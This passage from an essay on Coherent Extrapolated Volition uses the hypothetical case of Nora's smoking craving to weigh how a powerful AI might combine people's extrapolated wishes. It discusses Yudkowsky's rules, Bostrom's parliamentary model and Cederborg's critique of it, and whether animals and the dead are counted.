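Another of Yudkowsky's rules seems to protect Nora more. Preventing something should take less agreement than making something specific happen, and the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" but listen carefully for "no". Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

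Ending one woman's craving is a very specific thing to bring about, so a mild preference among her relatives shouldn't be enough. But someone could also describe the same act as preventing her from craving cigarettes, because when there are only two options, bringing one about is the same as preventing the other. The rule favours leaving Nora alone only if we treat her present condition as the starting point and count any change from it as something the AI brings about.

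Arbital reaches a similar result more directly. If people's extrapolated wishes converge on nobody being killed by a runaway AI but differ on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. Nora's craving looks more like a preference about toppings. The AI would then leave her tie unresolved, and she would keep the craving unless she did something about it herself.

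Yudkowsky also hoped for a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, instead of an AI that optimised every detail of their lives. But he changed his mind while finishing the essay, and decided that such limits describe a pleasant place to live, which extrapolated humanity might choose, and that programmers should generally not build them in. He reached the same conclusion about his rules on coherence and influence, because a requirement of broad agreement is hard to remove if removing it also requires broad agreement. So Nora's protection would depend on what everyone turned out to want.

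One questioner found this uncomfortable and asked for individual rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can only find out about such rights by asking people, and that writing in a list of rights would be taking over the world. When the questioner said the minority only wanted power over themselves, Yudkowsky answered that granting it would also be making a decision on humanity's behalf. A process that starts with everyone can later hand decisions to individuals, but one that starts with separate individuals can't redesign the rules for how they interact. He guessed that the eventual system would contain a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong.

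There is some reason to expect people to choose such rights. Yudkowsky observes that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side in a conflict hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Similarly, Nora's aunt wants her to lose the craving and her smoking friend wants her to keep it, but both probably want a say over their own desires. If most people want everyone to have that say, their wishes add up across billions of people, while opinions about Nora's smoking are scattered and often opposed. This is a reasonable hope, but Yudkowsky treats it as a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

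### Growing up together

Other people would influence Nora's wishes before anyone counted those wishes. The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should ask what people would become by dealing with one another, as they do in real life, rather than in isolation. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people kinder.

Extrapolating Nora as part of a group could remove her tie or create one. Suppose her desire to smoke and her wish to be rid of that desire would each have a strength of 6 if she reflected on her own. Years of conversation with people who had given up smoking might raise the wish to 7, while the same number of years with contented smokers might raise the desire to 7 instead. Either change would break the tie without anyone voting on her craving.

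If the aunt talks to Nora during the extrapolation, Nora can decide that her aunt is being silly, but she has no chance to answer if her aunt's preference is added directly to the total. Persuasion therefore seems a better way for other people to affect the outcome, as long as it really is persuasion.

It might not be, because Larry also grew up among other people, who taught him to be ashamed. More time with his neighbours might help them understand him, or it might make his shame worse. Yudkowsky allows that humanity's extrapolated volition may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating. But the people making that judgement would already have grown up under those influences, so the judgement may come too late for Larry.

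The AI might never look at Nora in this much detail. Yudkowsky suggests that most fine details about individuals may only add uncertainty, or may have too little in common with other people's wishes to matter. A population can be easier to predict than a person. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition. It could be this confident without knowing which side Nora would take, or whether she would take one.

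### A parliament with a lottery behind it

Arbital suggests a different way to combine people's desires, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*. Bostrom devised the model for someone who is uncertain which of several ethical theories is right. Delegates represent each theory in an imaginary parliament, where they bargain and vote, and they can use much of their limited influence on a decision that matters a great deal under their theory. In the version for groups, the delegates represent people. A small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could then prevent it if the others don't care much.

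This would suit a tied person better than a plain sum, in which Nora's indifference gets her nothing. Her delegate has no reason to use influence on whether she keeps the craving, but the aunt's delegate does. Nora's delegate could therefore agree to support losing the craving in return for the aunt's support on something Nora wants, such as a quieter street. If Nora minds other people deciding about her cravings, her delegate will ask for more or refuse.

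Any negotiation needs a baseline, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In Bostrom's model, the delegates bargain as though a lottery would then make one of them dictator, with each having an equal chance. The lottery never takes place, but it is meant to stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, since even a small group would have some chance of winning.

Thomas Cederborg points out a serious problem with this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will insist on that outcome unless the others agree to a lesser punishment. The others have to bargain as though the fanatics might win the lottery, so they may accept a terrible settlement to avoid a small chance of something much worse.

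Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital accepts the criticism and puts figures on it. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent and having nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99 per cent would do better to let the 1 per cent take the entire future, provided the 1 per cent left everyone else alone. Changing the figures shows how much this result depends on the size of the threat.

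| Share who would do harm | Harm, if heaven is worth 1 | Value of the lottery to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | −10 | 0.89 |
| 1 per cent | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1 per cent | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| 0.1 per cent | −100 | 0.899 |

In the third row, the majority would accept a settlement that was certain to leave them 9 worse off. If the fanatics also preferred it to a 1 per cent chance of doing their worst, both sides would agree to it. People will give up more to stop those who sincerely want to do more harm.

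Extrapolation might remove such desires entirely, or leave them in far fewer than 1 per cent of people. The last row shows that rarity helps a lot, but it is not a reliable safeguard, because a powerful AI could presumably think of punishments much worse than −100. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from the random-dictator baseline. But if we drop the lottery without replacing it, any solid majority can do what it likes to everyone else.

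Arbital describes another possible safeguard, a separate extrapolation of the people who contributed to building the AI. This extrapolation could accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole but not edit it. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolation rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The safeguard might exclude the fanatics, but it wouldn't stop the aunt from deciding about Nora's craving, because the aunt means no harm.

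### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg thinks the fanatics reveal a more general fault. The parliamentary AI adopts preferences about a person but gives her no meaningful influence over which ones. With billions of people taking part, one person's share of the decision is negligible, even when the decision is about her. He argues that every version of CEV has this fault, because the AI is supposed to do what a group wants. Even if the group wanted each person to run her own life, her protection would depend on billions of other people continuing to want that.

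Under his proposed modification, the AI should take a preference about a particular person into account only if the preference counts as concern for her well-being or if she would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule applies to everyone in the group.

| Person | What they want | Whether the AI would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | Whatever is best for Nora | Yes, but if both options are equally good for Nora, the sister has no preference between them |
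| Aunt | A niece without cravings | Only if Nora would approve |
| Former boyfriend | To see her go on struggling | Only if Nora would approve |
| Flatmate | A kitchen without smoke | Yes, if this is a preference about his kitchen rather than about Nora |

The filter often leaves nothing to break an exact tie. The AI ignores the aunt's preference unless Nora would approve of using it, and the sister has no preference. Nora could approve of letting her aunt decide, and the aunt's preference would then break the tie. But if Nora is also undecided about whether to allow this, she doesn't approve, so the AI ignores the aunt's preference and Nora is left to pick arbitrarily or toss a coin.

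If the clause about concern covers only people like the sister, who want what is good for Nora by her own standards, it can't break Nora's tie. But many people think addiction is bad for someone whatever she thinks of it, and their worry about Nora may be sincere, just as some people who punished heretics believed they were saving them. If the clause also counts these people's preferences, eight billion slightly worried strangers could again outweigh Nora, even when she clearly favours keeping the craving. The rule protects her only if her own standards largely determine what counts as concern for her.

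Cederborg's filter is much weaker than giving everyone a veto over the whole outcome. Suppose one person thinks any AI that fails to punish heretics is worse than having no AI at all, and one heretic objects to being punished. If both had a veto, nothing would be left for the AI to do. Under the filter, the first person's preference about the heretic doesn't count. But the AI has to decide whom each preference is about, and the flatmate example shows that this won't always be obvious.

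### Those whose wishes are not included

Suppose Nora has a cat that hates the smell of smoke. Under CEV, the AI extrapolates the wishes of living human beings, so the cat's discomfort counts only if one of them cares about it. Any concern Nora has for the cat is already part of her total. If she doesn't care, other people may, but the AI will then be counting their preferences, not the cat's.

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out of the extrapolation. Perhaps animals shouldn't have a say, and if they should, people's extrapolated wishes should lead them to include animals later. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as a world in which they ruled over other, suffering animals. However, Arbital concedes that similar arguments would support extrapolating only the people who built the AI, who could decide to include everyone else later.

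So the case rests mainly on a third argument, about fairness between people. Those who care about animals can use their share of influence to protect them, while people who disagree may think it unfair to give animals shares of their own. Animals can't support the project or withdraw support, and "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people might agree on without conflict.

But young children and uncontacted tribes can't support the project either, and Arbital includes them. Ignoring powerless people would be unkind, they will be there in the future, and their relatives might object if the AI left them out. The first two reasons also apply to Nora's cat, and the third applies to some extent if she is fond of it. The only remaining reason to exclude the cat is the simplicity of the boundary, which may help people agree but doesn't show that the cat matters less.

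If the AI extrapolated only men, women's interests would count only as far as men cared about them on reflection. Extrapolated men might care a great deal, but few women would think this good enough. Animals have more reason to worry than women would in that case, given how people treat animals on factory farms. Artificial minds that could suffer would also have more reason to worry, and they might exist in enormous numbers.

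Defenders can reply that very few people would want animals to suffer once nobody gained from it, so even a small group who cared strongly could protect them. This reply seems likely to hold for deliberate cruelty, but it is less reassuring where people would have to give up something they valued to protect animals, or where suffering was a side effect that few people noticed.

Yudkowsky discusses a problem with extrapolating infants that also applies to animals. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in its mind might turn the baby into something its parents would find horrifying. It is even harder to say what a cat would want if it knew more and thought faster. But an AI could consider the cat's comfort without extrapolating its wishes, just as Nora can open a window without asking what the cat would think of smoking on reflection.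 Yudkowsky prefers to start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

The boundary is disputed for people too. Arbital leaves out the dead, on the grounds that the living can choose to include them and the dead won't complain. One reader of the page thought the living were not such an obvious choice. Someone might prefer to include everyone who has ever lived, weight people by their present influence, or count the people who would have existed in future generations.

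If Nora is exactly tied, such choices could decide what happens to her. Suppose the people now alive, taken together, favour her losing the craving by 1, and her late grandfather would have favoured her keeping it by 2. In a plain sum, she loses the craving if the AI counts only the living, and keeps it if the AI also counts him.
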